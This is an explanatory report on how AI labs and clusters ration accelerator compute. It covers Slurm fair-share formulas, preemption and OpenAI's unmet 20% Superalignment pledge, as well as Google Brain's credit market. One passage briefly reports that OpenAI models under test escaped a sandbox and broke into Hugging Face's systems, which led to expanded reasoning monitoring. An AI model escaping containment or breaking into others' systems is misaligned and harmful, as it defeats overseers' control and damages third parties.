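# How Organizations Divide Scarce AI Computing Power, and What Research That Allows

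## How shared accelerators are rationed

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The most common kind is the GPU (graphics processing unit), and Google makes its own, the TPU (tensor processing unit). Accelerators are expensive, and a large model needs thousands of them working together, so organizations buy or rent them in clusters that many people share. AI companies, universities, national computing centres and cloud providers all get more requests than their accelerators can handle, so each has rules for who gets them, for how long, and who can take them back.

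Computing power, or compute, is usually measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so a run on 1,000 GPUs for 30 days takes 720,000 GPU-hours. According to the research group Epoch AI, the general price trend for renting an H100, a widely used NVIDIA GPU, is about $2 an hour. At that price, the run would cost about $1.4 million.

### What a lab spends compute on

An AI company needs accelerators for inference (running finished models to answer customers' requests), for final training runs, which produce the models it releases, and for experiments, whether or not they lead up to a final run.

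Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024. Press reports based on documents OpenAI had shown investors gave $1.8 billion for inference, $3 billion for training and a $1 billion charge for research compute, whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which gives $2 billion of research compute for 2024 and $5 billion for research and development (R&D) as a whole. Only about $500 million of the R&D total, roughly a tenth, went to the final training runs of released models, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

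The inputs are uncertain because the investor documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the final quarter, and Epoch AI reconstructed the cost of the final runs itself. For GPT-4.5, the model with the best evidence, Epoch AI's ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Even at the top of every range, that run would cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D total. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that published their R&D compute spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They add that these are shares of spending rather than of computation performed, since GPUs used for experiments sit idle more between runs and spend more time on failed jobs and debugging.

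Budgets have grown a great deal since 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. The one-tenth figure describes one company in one year, though the newer totals don't contradict it.

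If final training runs take only roughly a tenth of R&D spending, most of the competition for compute inside a lab is over experiments. A final run is one large commitment that leaders plan for months. The rest of the spending covers trials at various scales, the generation of artificial training data, basic research and models that are never released, and teams compete for this share week after week. They compete because, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, though without researchers there is nothing worth running on it.

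### Three layers of decision

Three decisions determine whether and when a researcher's job runs. First, leaders divide compute among serving customers, developing the next model, and research. Managers, or an allocation committee that reviews proposals, then divide the research share among projects. Finally, software called a scheduler selects which waiting job runs next and assigns it to machines.

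Each decision limits the ones below it. If leaders move half the research cluster to a product launch, no scheduler setting will bring it back. A lower decision can also undercut a higher one, since a project with a generous award gets little computing time if the scheduler always puts more urgent jobs first. A researcher whose job does not start usually cannot tell which of the three decisions is holding it up. Kunkerkar (2026), in *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters*, studied Kueue, the standard queueing system for clusters that run on Kubernetes, and notes that its users see the word "Pending" with no hint whether that means minutes or hours. Some jobs will never start unless somebody changes the configuration, because they ask for more than their queue's own allotment plus the most it may borrow from other queues.

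### Queues and priority levels

The simplest rule for a scheduler is first come, first served. Suppose 60 accelerators are free and the job at the head of the queue needs 64. If the scheduler applies the rule strictly, all 60 sit idle while everyone behind that job waits, including a student who needs one accelerator for ten minutes. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking. Letting smaller jobs run first fixes this, but they may keep taking accelerators as soon as any are free, so 64 are never free at once and the large job never runs. This is known as starvation, where a job or project gets nothing because the system always serves others first.

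*Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise called backfill, used in the scheduler that the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE built for AI clusters. Small jobs may run ahead of a blocked large job, but once the large job has waited past a set limit, the scheduler stops the small jobs, interrupting other users' work, and gives their machines to the large one.

Zeng and colleagues report that in clusters with tens of thousands of GPUs, more than 90% of jobs use fewer than eight GPUs and together take less than a tenth of GPU time, while jobs on 256 GPUs or more take over half. A rule can therefore satisfy nearly all users and still work badly for the large jobs that take most of the GPU time. *DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem at a university cluster with a first-come queue, where short exploratory jobs waited a median of 47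 minutes, longer than they typically ran.

An operator who wants every expensive chip busy has to accept long queues, whatever rule orders the jobs. Kunkerkar shows that, under certain assumptions, average waiting time grows at most in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of capacity in demand. Raising ρ from 90% to 99% multiplies that bound by ten.

Priority levels let urgent work go first. A team repairing a failed customer service should not have to wait behind a week of experiments. But a low-priority job can wait indefinitely, without anyone having decided to reject it, because more urgent work keeps arriving. Over time, high priority may also become the only way to get accelerators. Every team then has reason to claim it, and the label no longer distinguishes urgent jobs from the rest.

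### Quotas, borrowing and preemption

A quota is the most accelerators that a team or project may use at one time. It protects small teams from large ones but leaves some machines idle. Wang and colleagues recorded a week of activity on their university cluster, where 12 groups shared 219 GPUs under fixed monthly quotas. Groups used up their quotas in daytime bursts and left them idle afterwards, so jobs queued even though average use of the GPUs' computing capacity was 19.8%. Part of the low use came from jobs that used their GPUs lightly even when running, but monthly quotas are also poorly suited to demand that changes hourly.

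The usual remedy for unused quota is to let other teams borrow it. Kant allows this in its shared mode, while its isolated mode keeps each team strictly within its own quota. Kueue also allows borrowing, with limits on how much each queue may borrow or lend. Wang and colleagues combined borrowing with better job ordering and with placing two jobs on one GPU. In simulations based on records of real jobs, their scheduler cut average queueing delay by 46%, though their live test used only 16 GPUs.

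To get its accelerators back, a lender needs preemption, which means stopping a running job to give its machines to another. Kant preempts jobs when a higher-priority job arrives, when the owner of a quota reclaims what it lent, or when a blocked large job has waited too long. Most of the following examples use the Slurm scheduler. Depending on the setup, a job stopped by Slurm can stay suspended until the other job ends or return to the queue and start on other machines, as Niflheim's *Slurm job scheduler* explains.

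How much work a preempted job loses depends on its checkpoints, the saved states from which it can resume. A ten-day run on borrowed machines that their owner reclaims every week will never finish without them. If the run saves a checkpoint every hour, it loses at most an hour of computing at each interruption, plus the time it waits for machines. Preempted jobs also lengthen the queue they rejoin. Zeng and colleagues warn that frequent preemption can set off a chain of such adjustments and starve low-priority jobs, so Kant preempts only under strict conditions.

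Somebody also has to choose which job to stop, and here a sensible rule can work against long projects. Wang and colleagues give each candidate a cost and stop the cheapest. For a single job, with their default setting, the cost is

cost = (1 + 0.5 × C) / T

where T is the predicted time the job still needs and C measures the disruption it has already suffered. A job with 2 hours left costs 0.5. A job with 200 hours left costs 0.005, and raising C from 0 to 1 brings it only to 0.0075. The long job goes first. That is reasonable from the operator's side, since stopping a job just before it finishes is wasteful, and the rule never touches jobs that run within a team's own quota. It does mean that a project with long runs should count on the accelerators it is guaranteed and treat borrowed ones as a bonus.

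### How Slurm ranks jobs

Slurm is open-source software that began in scientific computing. NVIDIA, which acquired Slurm's developer, SchedMD, says that Slurm runs on more than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers and that developers of large AI models also use it. Its formulas quantify much of what people mean by a fair queue.

According to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, the priority of a waiting job is a weighted sum. Leaving out a few minor terms:

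priority = (W_age × age) + (W_fairshare × fair-share) + (W_size × job size) + (W_partition × partition) + (W_QOS × QOS)

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and the administrator chooses the weights W. Age is how long the job has waited, up to a maximum. Job size can favour large or small jobs. A partition is a named group of machines, and QOS ("quality of service") is a class of service that a user requests for a job. Fair-share lowers the priority of groups that have recently used more than their assigned share.

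The classic fair-share factor comes from an older edition of the manual, Slurm's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*:

F = 2^(−U/S)

S is the share of the machine that the organization has promised to a group, and U is the group's share of recent use. Past use loses half its weight after each half-life, which is seven days by default. A group with a 10% share that accounts for 20% of recent use has U/S = 2, so its factor is 2^(−2), or 0.25. A group that has used nothing has a factor of 1.

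| Recent use by a group with a 10% share | U/S | Classic factor F |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.06 |

One of SchedMD's sample configurations gives fair-share a weight of 10,000, gives age, job size and partition 1,000 each, and switches QOS off. With the classic factor, the group at 0.25 gets 2,500 points from fair-share and the idle group gets 10,000. The other three terms can add at most 3,000 points in total, so the heavy user catches up because its past use fades, not because its jobs have waited longer. Real weights are often less uneven. On its Kestrel machine, the US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) assigns 52% of the weight to fair-share, 29% to job size (larger jobs rank higher), 10% to QOS, 5% to partition and 4% to age.

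Under fair-share, a group far above its share can still run whenever the machine would otherwise be idle, which is the rule's great advantage over fixed quotas. Its weakness, for a project that computes unevenly, is that a group cannot keep saving up unused time. Suppose the group with a factor of 0.25 stops computing while the rest of the cluster carries on as before. With a seven-day half-life, its factor returns to 0.5 after one week and exceeds 0.99 after eight. Waiting longer gains it nothing more, so a team that spends ten months preparing an experiment stands no higher in the queue than one that took two months off. When the team then uses half the cluster for a week, its factor falls to about 0.18. The job already running continues unless it is preempted, but the follow-up job starts far down the queue. Sites can soften this effect with a longer half-life. NLR uses two weeks, and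 the University of Surrey's *Job priority and “Fairshare”*, which still documents the classic formula, gives 30 days.

Since release 19.05, Slurm has computed the score this way only if an administrator selects that method. The default is now Fair Tree, which Cox and Morrison developed at Brigham Young University and describe in *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*. It first computes S/U for each account and compares accounts only with their siblings, those under the same parent in the organization's tree. The group that used twice its share gets 0.5 and the idle group gets infinity. Slurm then sorts the accounts and ranks their users, working from the highest account to the lowest. A user's final factor is that rank divided by the number of users, with the top user at 1. Among ten groups of one user each, the idle group still scores 1 if it is the only idle one. Because only the order of the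 groups matters, not the size of the overuse, the heavy user might get 0.1 or 0.7, depending on how many others have overused their shares by more.

A user's position in the account tree also affects priority. Under Fair Tree, if one account ranks above its sibling, all of its users rank above all of the sibling's users. Someone who has never run a job, but whose department computes heavily, therefore queues behind everyone in departments that compute less. The classic method had a milder version of this effect. In the old manual's worked example, one user scores 0.125 without having submitted any jobs. For a small safety team, whether it has its own account or sits under a large research division may matter more than its nominal share.

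The exponential formula is still available as an option. Slurm's *Depth-Oblivious Fair-share Factor*, part of release 25.11, describes a variant that gives the same result as the classic formula for top-level accounts.

Slurm ranks jobs first by whether they can preempt others, then by whether they have an advance reservation, then by the priority tier of their partition, and only then by the weighted sum. An administrator who puts product work in a higher tier therefore overrides fair-share, regardless of the weights. An advance reservation can also give a research project priority over fair-share, if someone with authority approves it.

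### Time budgets, markets and peer review

Quotas limit how much a team can use at once. A time budget instead grants a team a share of accelerator time, which it can use whenever it is ready within a set period. This suits uneven work much better than a priority score that gives less weight to older use. Slurm can enforce time budgets if the administrator turns off this decay and resets usage totals monthly, quarterly or yearly. However, SchedMD advises sites to keep the decay, to avoid "not having anything running on your cluster" when groups have used up their budgets. Other likely problems are a rush to use remaining time before each reset, and projects that need time over several periods but are promised it for only one. Some organizations consider the tradeoff worthwhile, including the Allen Institute for AI, which replaced priorities with time budgets.

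In an internal market, teams receive credits and bid for accelerators, so the price rises when many teams want them at once. This makes teams consider how much a run is worth to them. But a team's bid depends on how many credits it has as well as on the value of its work, and managers still have to decide how many credits each team gets. Teams may also hoard credits or machines in case of future shortages. Google ran a credit market like this before it switched to central allocation.

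Under peer review, the normal method at national supercomputers, outside experts judge written proposals and the best receive a fixed amount of computing time. It is the only rule here based directly on scientific merit. The process is slow, and applicants must say months ahead what they will run and how much compute it will take. Reviewers choosing between proposals will tend to trust the one whose outcome they can picture.

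### Long-horizon safety research

Safety research is meant to make AI systems behave as intended, or to detect when they do not. Capability research is meant to make them more able. The two can overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Long-horizon, non-product safety research is safety research that no product depends on and whose results people expect only after several budget periods, roughly a year or more. For example, researchers might train a series of models from scratch, changing one condition in each, and study over a year or two when a tendency to deceive appears and whether a monitoring tool catches it.

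Plenty of safety research projects are short. Testing a finished model may take a few GPUs for an afternoon, and most schedulers handle that well. Long projects have three features that matter when compute is scarce.

Long runs are preempted more often than short ones, lower the fair-share score for later jobs, and may outlast the budget they started on. Good checkpoints prevent much of the damage from interruptions, but an interrupted job still has to wait for accelerators before it can resume.

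Research that depends on training a series of models has uncertain results. At the end of a quarter the team may have only half the series and no finding, while a neighbouring team can point to a better benchmark score. This difference has little effect on the scheduler, which doesn't take findings into account, but it matters a great deal to the managers and committees who renew the allocation. Exploratory capability research is also uncertain, but it might at least lead to a better model to sell.

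The work also has no paying customer, so nobody outside the organization complains when it stops, and the delay can't be priced in lost revenue. This matters most where leaders divide compute between purposes, because the alternative use of the same accelerators has a known dollar value. In a market, a team without paying customers can bid only with credits that someone chose to give it.

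## OpenAI's quarterly budgets and its 20 percent safety pledge

At OpenAI, executives make the decisions that matter most to a long safety project, well before any job reaches a scheduler. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2025 interview that top executives split compute between research and products, the chief scientist and the head of research divide the research share, and a small team moves GPUs between projects.

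OpenAI reassesses its compute budgets every quarter, according to Kahn's 2024 Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Between the quarterly meetings, researchers with a new project can request "flex" compute, which is GPU capacity beyond their budget. In a 2026 interview with taekim, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that OpenAI had been short of compute for many years and that every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much they get. "The most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation," he said.

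Quarterly budgets suit a company whose plans change every few months, but they are harder on a two-year project, which needs seven renewals after its first grant. If each renewal has a 90% chance of success and the decisions are independent, the project has a 48% chance of reaching the end (0.9 to the seventh power). With a 95% chance each time, it has a 70% chance. Real reviews aren't independent, since a project with a powerful sponsor will tend to pass all of them and a project without one may fail early. Long projects therefore depend heavily on their sponsors, as one OpenAI team found out.

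### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The wording became important later. "Secured to date" limits the promise to what OpenAI had in July 2023, so chips it bought afterwards don't count. "Secured" could also include capacity that OpenAI had under contract but had not yet received. In the body of the announcement, OpenAI wrote that the compute was for solving "the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its main basic research bet and said it expected many teams to contribute. In the short summary at the top, however,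 it announced the team and the 20% in a single sentence. Most people took the 20% to be the team's budget, which was a natural reading.

The promise was valuable to OpenAI as well as to the team. In a 2026 New Yorker investigation, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz estimated that the pledged compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

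According to Kahn's sources, the team received far less than 20% in the regular quarterly budget and asked for flex compute to make up some of the difference. Flex compute is meant to let teams pursue good ideas without waiting for the next budget meeting, but the same leadership that decided the quarterly budget also decided these requests, and it routinely refused them. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati answered Fortune's requests for comment.

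The team lost its sponsor, Sutskever, in November 2023. As a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave him the news. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. He never came back to work, though he formally stayed at OpenAI until May 2024. According to some press reports, he still led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources say he had no part in directing it after Thanksgiving. They also say that nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its compute.

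OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. The team had lasted ten months of its planned four years. Leike wrote afterwards on X that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research had become harder and harder to do.

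Altman and Brockman replied publicly that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. The approach they described relied much more on close feedback and rigorous testing of models under development than on working out in theory how to make future models safe. This is a defensible view of how safety research makes progress, but it also favours work that can show results within a budget period or two.

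The team did produce research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute blocked the team's "more ambitious ideas", but the article doesn't describe them. Without a list of refused experiments, outsiders can't tell whether the team lost a few large training runs or a whole line of research, or whether the refused projects were better than those that got the GPUs.

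### Where the accounts agree and differ

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said the team never had anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both.

They differed over when the trouble began. Five said access to compute got worse after the November 2023 fight over Altman. One disputed that and said the team had had problems from the beginning. Both could be right, since a bad situation can get worse, but the timing affects the explanation. Office politics would be the main cause if the shortage began after Sutskever lost his standing. But if the team was short of compute from the start, OpenAI had never budgeted what it promised, and a sponsor could at most have eased the shortage.

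The New Yorker's reporting fits the second explanation better. In the passages that thezvi quotes, four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. If an executive who helped decide the requests believed this, the team was unlikely to get the full amount even while Sutskever was there to ask for it.

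The researchers also believed that OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Counting GPUs overstates the computing capacity of a team with older chips. Suppose a team has 2% of the chips, all of them old, and all the other chips are new. If an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, the team has about 0.7% of the computing capacity. Older clusters may also be unable to run the newest models efficiently, and a team working on future AI would most want to study those models.

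The New Yorker and Fortune investigations corroborate each other less than they appear to, because the team had only about 25 members at the end and some of The New Yorker's four sources may also be among Fortune's six. Still, Leike complained about compute under his own name, and OpenAI has given no figure that contradicts the estimates.

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI explained the pledge in a letter to US senators who had asked about safety at the company. It wrote that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety "over a multi-year period", and that this was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". It said that it was still keeping the commitment. Altman made the same point on X.

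This reply has some basis in the announcement, where OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But it broadens the promise by making the compute available to the whole company rather than mainly to one team, and for "AI safety" rather than superintelligence alignment. AI safety can include training a current chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, which OpenAI would have to do anyway to sell it. The category could be even wider by now. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation, Altman said only that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

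The company-wide reading also doesn't explain the refusals. Even if the 20% was for safety work in general, the team with the most direct claim to it was still getting 1% or 2%, and OpenAI has not shown which other safety teams were using the rest. There is strong evidence that Superalignment was short of compute. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI has broken its promise as literally worded, partly because the four years don't end until July 2027 and partly because OpenAI never defined what it would count.

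### What 20 percent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never gave the team a clear way of calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the compute in the fourth year.

To see how much these differ, suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 accelerators by July 2023, a number invented to keep the arithmetic simple. An accelerator-year is one accelerator in use for a year, or 8,760 GPU-hours.

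| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total accelerator-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 5% each year | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Mostly in the last year | 100 | 200 | 200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

Under the 20%-a-year reading, the team would get about 70 million GPU-hours in total, compared with 17.5 million under the 5% reading. The back-loaded schedule has the same total as 5% a year but provides only 100 accelerators in the first year, a twentieth of the number under the 20% reading. A team planning a series of training runs could do very different research in these three cases. OpenAI disbanded Superalignment before the first year was over, so the team would never have received the later allocations.

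The reported 1% to 2% is far below 20% and looks well below 5%, but the percentages have different bases. The New Yorker's sources gave a share of the company's compute, while the pledge referred to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the fleet had doubled by the spring of 2024, 2% of it would equal 4% of the 2023 amount. If it had tripled, 2% would equal 6%. If "secured" included chips that had not yet arrived, the 2023 base would be larger and the team's share of it smaller. On these figures alone, the team's share could just about fit the 5% reading under favourable assumptions and easily fits the back-loaded one, so the pledge gives a research team very little to plan with.

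ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' published policies, also points out that OpenAI lists the commitment among its safety standards without saying there how anyone could verify it.

### A fixed amount in a growing fleet

Even the most generous reading would have given safety a shrinking part of OpenAI's compute, because the promise was a share of the 2023 stock and the stock keeps growing. If a team receives a share p of the original stock and the fleet grows by a factor g each year, its share of the whole fleet after t years is

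share = p / g^t

The table illustrates what happens if the fleet starts at 100 units in July 2023 and triples every year. OpenAI has not published the size of its fleet for each year.

| Years after the pledge | Size of fleet | 20 units as a share of the fleet | 5 units as a share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

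Tripling is a plausible assumption. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's compute, about $7 billion spent in 2024 and $50 billion committed for 2026, imply growth of about 2.7 times a year. The two figures measure slightly different things. Because a dollar usually buys more computing power each year, the fleet may also have grown faster than the spending.

Growth also means that OpenAI can keep the promise late with a smaller share of its compute. In the illustration, the 20%-a-year reading requires 80 units of compute over the four years (20 a year). OpenAI could have provided nothing for three years and then delivered all 80 in the fourth, using about 3% of that year's fleet. The 5% reading requires 20 units in total, or 0.7% of the fourth year's fleet. OpenAI is now in that fourth year, so it may well be able to meet the literal terms by July 2027 while taking little compute from its other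 work, but that would not help the researchers who needed the compute in 2023 and 2024.

A shrinking share of compute doesn't hurt some kinds of research if the amount stays the same. An experiment that needed 500 GPUs in 2023 can still run on 500 GPUs, and newer chips would finish it sooner. But a safety team that wants to know how the newest models behave has to work at their scale, which grows with the fleet. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was its first model trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, as Brockman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. With a fixed allocation from 2023, a team could repeat experiments from that period but would no longer have enough compute to study a current model. If the team had kept 20% of the whole fleet, its allocation in the illustration would have grown from 20 units to 540. Some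 later proposals therefore set the safety share as a fraction of current compute.

### Compute for safety in 2026

In the same interview Brockman said of Astra that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but he gave no figure. When OpenAI announced a grant for independent alignment researchers, it wrote that labs like itself are uniquely placed to do the alignment research that needs frontier models and significant compute, which outsiders often can't do. If that is right, how much compute such labs allocate to this research matters more, but OpenAI didn't give its share in the announcement either.

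OpenAI did publish one new 20% figure, which is easy to confuse with the old pledge but measures the compute used for monitoring. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from a sandbox (a closed test environment) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said that it would not bill customers for the extra compute.

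The monitoring uses 20% as much compute as the work it monitors, and OpenAI has not said how much of its compute it monitors. If the monitoring covered a tenth of the other work, it would take about 2% of all compute. If it covered everything, it would take about 17% (20 parts in 120). Either could be a large amount of compute at OpenAI's present size, but it would serve a different purpose from long-horizon research. Monitoring is part of running a model, so it grows as people use the model more, and OpenAI can't postpone it while the model is running, whereas executives can move a two-year research project to the next quarter. OpenAI's total compute for safety could therefore rise a great deal without any increase for long-horizon research.

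The same events freed GPUs for safety work. Safety rules led OpenAI to stop reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and to put its largest planned training run on hold. From July 20 to August 6, most of the GPUs still doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models were testing safety and security improvements, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

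On August 7 OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, and restricted work on it to more secure environments. In the following week the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of these GPUs beforehand and that the total fell by only about 2%. Colleagues told the team behind the study that researchers had found other uses for the GPUs.

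OpenAI concludes that compute under new controls "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise". So a pause in one kind of capability research doesn't by itself give safety researchers more GPUs. Someone has to assign them the freed machines quickly, because other teams already have experiments waiting. The episode also shows that OpenAI can move compute quickly when its leaders consider the reason urgent. It reassigned a large group of GPUs within a week in August, whereas the Superalignment team spent months asking for flex compute.

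### AI agents as a new use of research compute

Researchers now also use compute to run AI agents, which are models that write code, run experiments and carry out other tasks with limited supervision. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organization was using more than $600 of AI a day, valued at the prices outside customers pay, and a member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up published on November 18, reports that the median had reached $2,400 a day. That increase fits the trend in Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

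At $2 per GPU-hour, $2,400 would rent 50 GPUs for 24 hours. The actual number of GPUs is probably lower, since OpenAI's customer prices should cover more than chip rental. A team of 25, the size of Superalignment at its end, would use $60,000 of AI a day if its average matched the November median, or about $15 million over 250 working days. These figures exclude the cost of training any models for experiments.

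OpenAI's figures don't separate safety researchers from the rest, and its "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the median doesn't show what a safety team gets. It is also unclear whether OpenAI limits how much its staff can use agents. If it sets limits by team, a small safety group could work more slowly than other teams as well as run fewer experiments.

Agents could help a long safety project by taking over much of the coding and troubleshooting, but they give the same help to every rival project. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly. It expects that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Researchers who once needed a month to prepare their next experiment may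 now be ready in a week, and they will want GPUs for it. People still choose among those requests, and high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced in August.

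## Google's change from an internal credit market to central allocation

At OpenAI, executives decide how much compute each research team gets. Google Brain, which Google started in 2011, left much of that decision to individual researchers. They held credits and spent them on chips in an internal market. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, the London AI lab it had bought in 2014. The combined lab, Google DeepMind, now allocates compute first to Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

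### How the Google Brain market worked

Three former employees have publicly described the market, in which each researcher received credits to buy chips and the price moved with demand. Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie spoke to Bloomberg for a May 2026 article, which The Star also published as *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*. David Luan, who helped lead Google Brain for about a year, explained the market in a 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*.

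None of the three gave figures for the size of the market, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a lab has 2,000 accelerators and 200 researchers, who each get 100 credits a week. If they all spend all their credits, the price settles at 10 credits per accelerator for the week, and each researcher gets 10 accelerators. If half the researchers are on holiday and don't spend their credits, the price falls to 5 and each of the others gets 20 accelerators.

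Goldie said that some researchers got more computing power by pooling their credits and using those of teammates who were on vacation or asleep. In the example, one member of a group of 21 could run a job on 210 accelerators if the other 20 gave up their own work for a week.

The market gave researchers the independence to pursue unfashionable questions as long as they kept receiving credits, but it didn't guarantee them any particular amount of compute. If demand doubled the price, the same credits bought half as many chips, and a run planned for four weeks took about eight. A time budget fixed in accelerator-hours doesn't shrink when the price rises.

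### The 2009 auction

Google had tried an internal market for computing before Brain existed. In *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*, Stokely, Winget and colleagues (2009) describe auctions in which Google's engineering teams traded long-term quotas for processors, memory and disk space. In Brain's market, individuals instead held credits and spent them on AI chips. Brain's market may have descended from the earlier auctions, but that is a guess based on the resemblance.

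The case for an auction was that a central operator can't know which teams could easily move their software to an emptier cluster and which would need months of engineering to do it. An operator who sets quotas by hand has to guess. If crowded clusters cost more, the teams that can move easily have a reason to do so.

Google gave each team a budget in internal dollars. A team that wanted resources listed one or more bundles it would accept, such as a set of processors, memory and disk in one cluster or the same set in another, and the most it would pay. Sellers gave the least they would take. Software then ran what economists call a clock auction:

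1. It set a starting price for each resource, equal to the real cost multiplied by a factor that rose with how full the cluster was.
2. For each buyer, it picked the cheapest acceptable bundle at current prices, or nothing if even that bundle cost more than the buyer's limit.
3. It added up demand and raised the price of every resource that was short.
4. It repeated the last two steps until no resource was short. All the winners then paid the same price per unit.

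A team got a whole bundle or nothing. This rule would suit AI training well, since half the accelerators a large run needs may be useless.

Google ran six experimental auctions over several months. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, the software found prices in a few minutes. Prices rose in crowded clusters, where some large teams sold their quotas and moved, while others paid a large premium to stay. Teams learned to profit from price differences between auctions. Google responded by designing a stricter budgeting process to discourage hoarding and inflated requests.

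Stokely and colleagues don't explain how Google initially divided the budget dollars among teams, which is the decision that matters most to a team with no product.

### Did the market cost Google GPT-3?

Google had looked better placed than OpenAI to build GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 is based on, in 2017. One of them, Noam Shazeer, was already talking about models with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Luan, who was leading engineering at OpenAI, told Latent Space that he woke up every day worried that Google would build such a model first.

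Luan later went to Google to lead its work on language models and decided that the credit market was a large part of why Google had fallen behind OpenAI. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job, he said, first had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. He thinks Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs, and that it would then have beaten OpenAI easily.

The arithmetic supports his account of how hard this was. In the invented lab, 20 colleagues are a tenth of the staff, and their credits buy a tenth of the accelerators. A run on half the accelerators would take the credits of half the lab. The colleagues would also have to hand over their credits, because stopping work hardly helps. If 20 people sit out a week and keep their credits, the price drops from 10 to 9, and everyone else gets about 11 accelerators instead of 10. Each donor would give up a week of research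 for somebody else's project, and would have to do it again the next week if the training run was long.

Luan's account is valuable because he is one of few people to have held senior research jobs at both companies. But he was at OpenAI while it was scaling up GPT-3, and only saw Brain's market from the inside afterwards. His account is also flattering to OpenAI, which he says won because it "took big swings" and focused.

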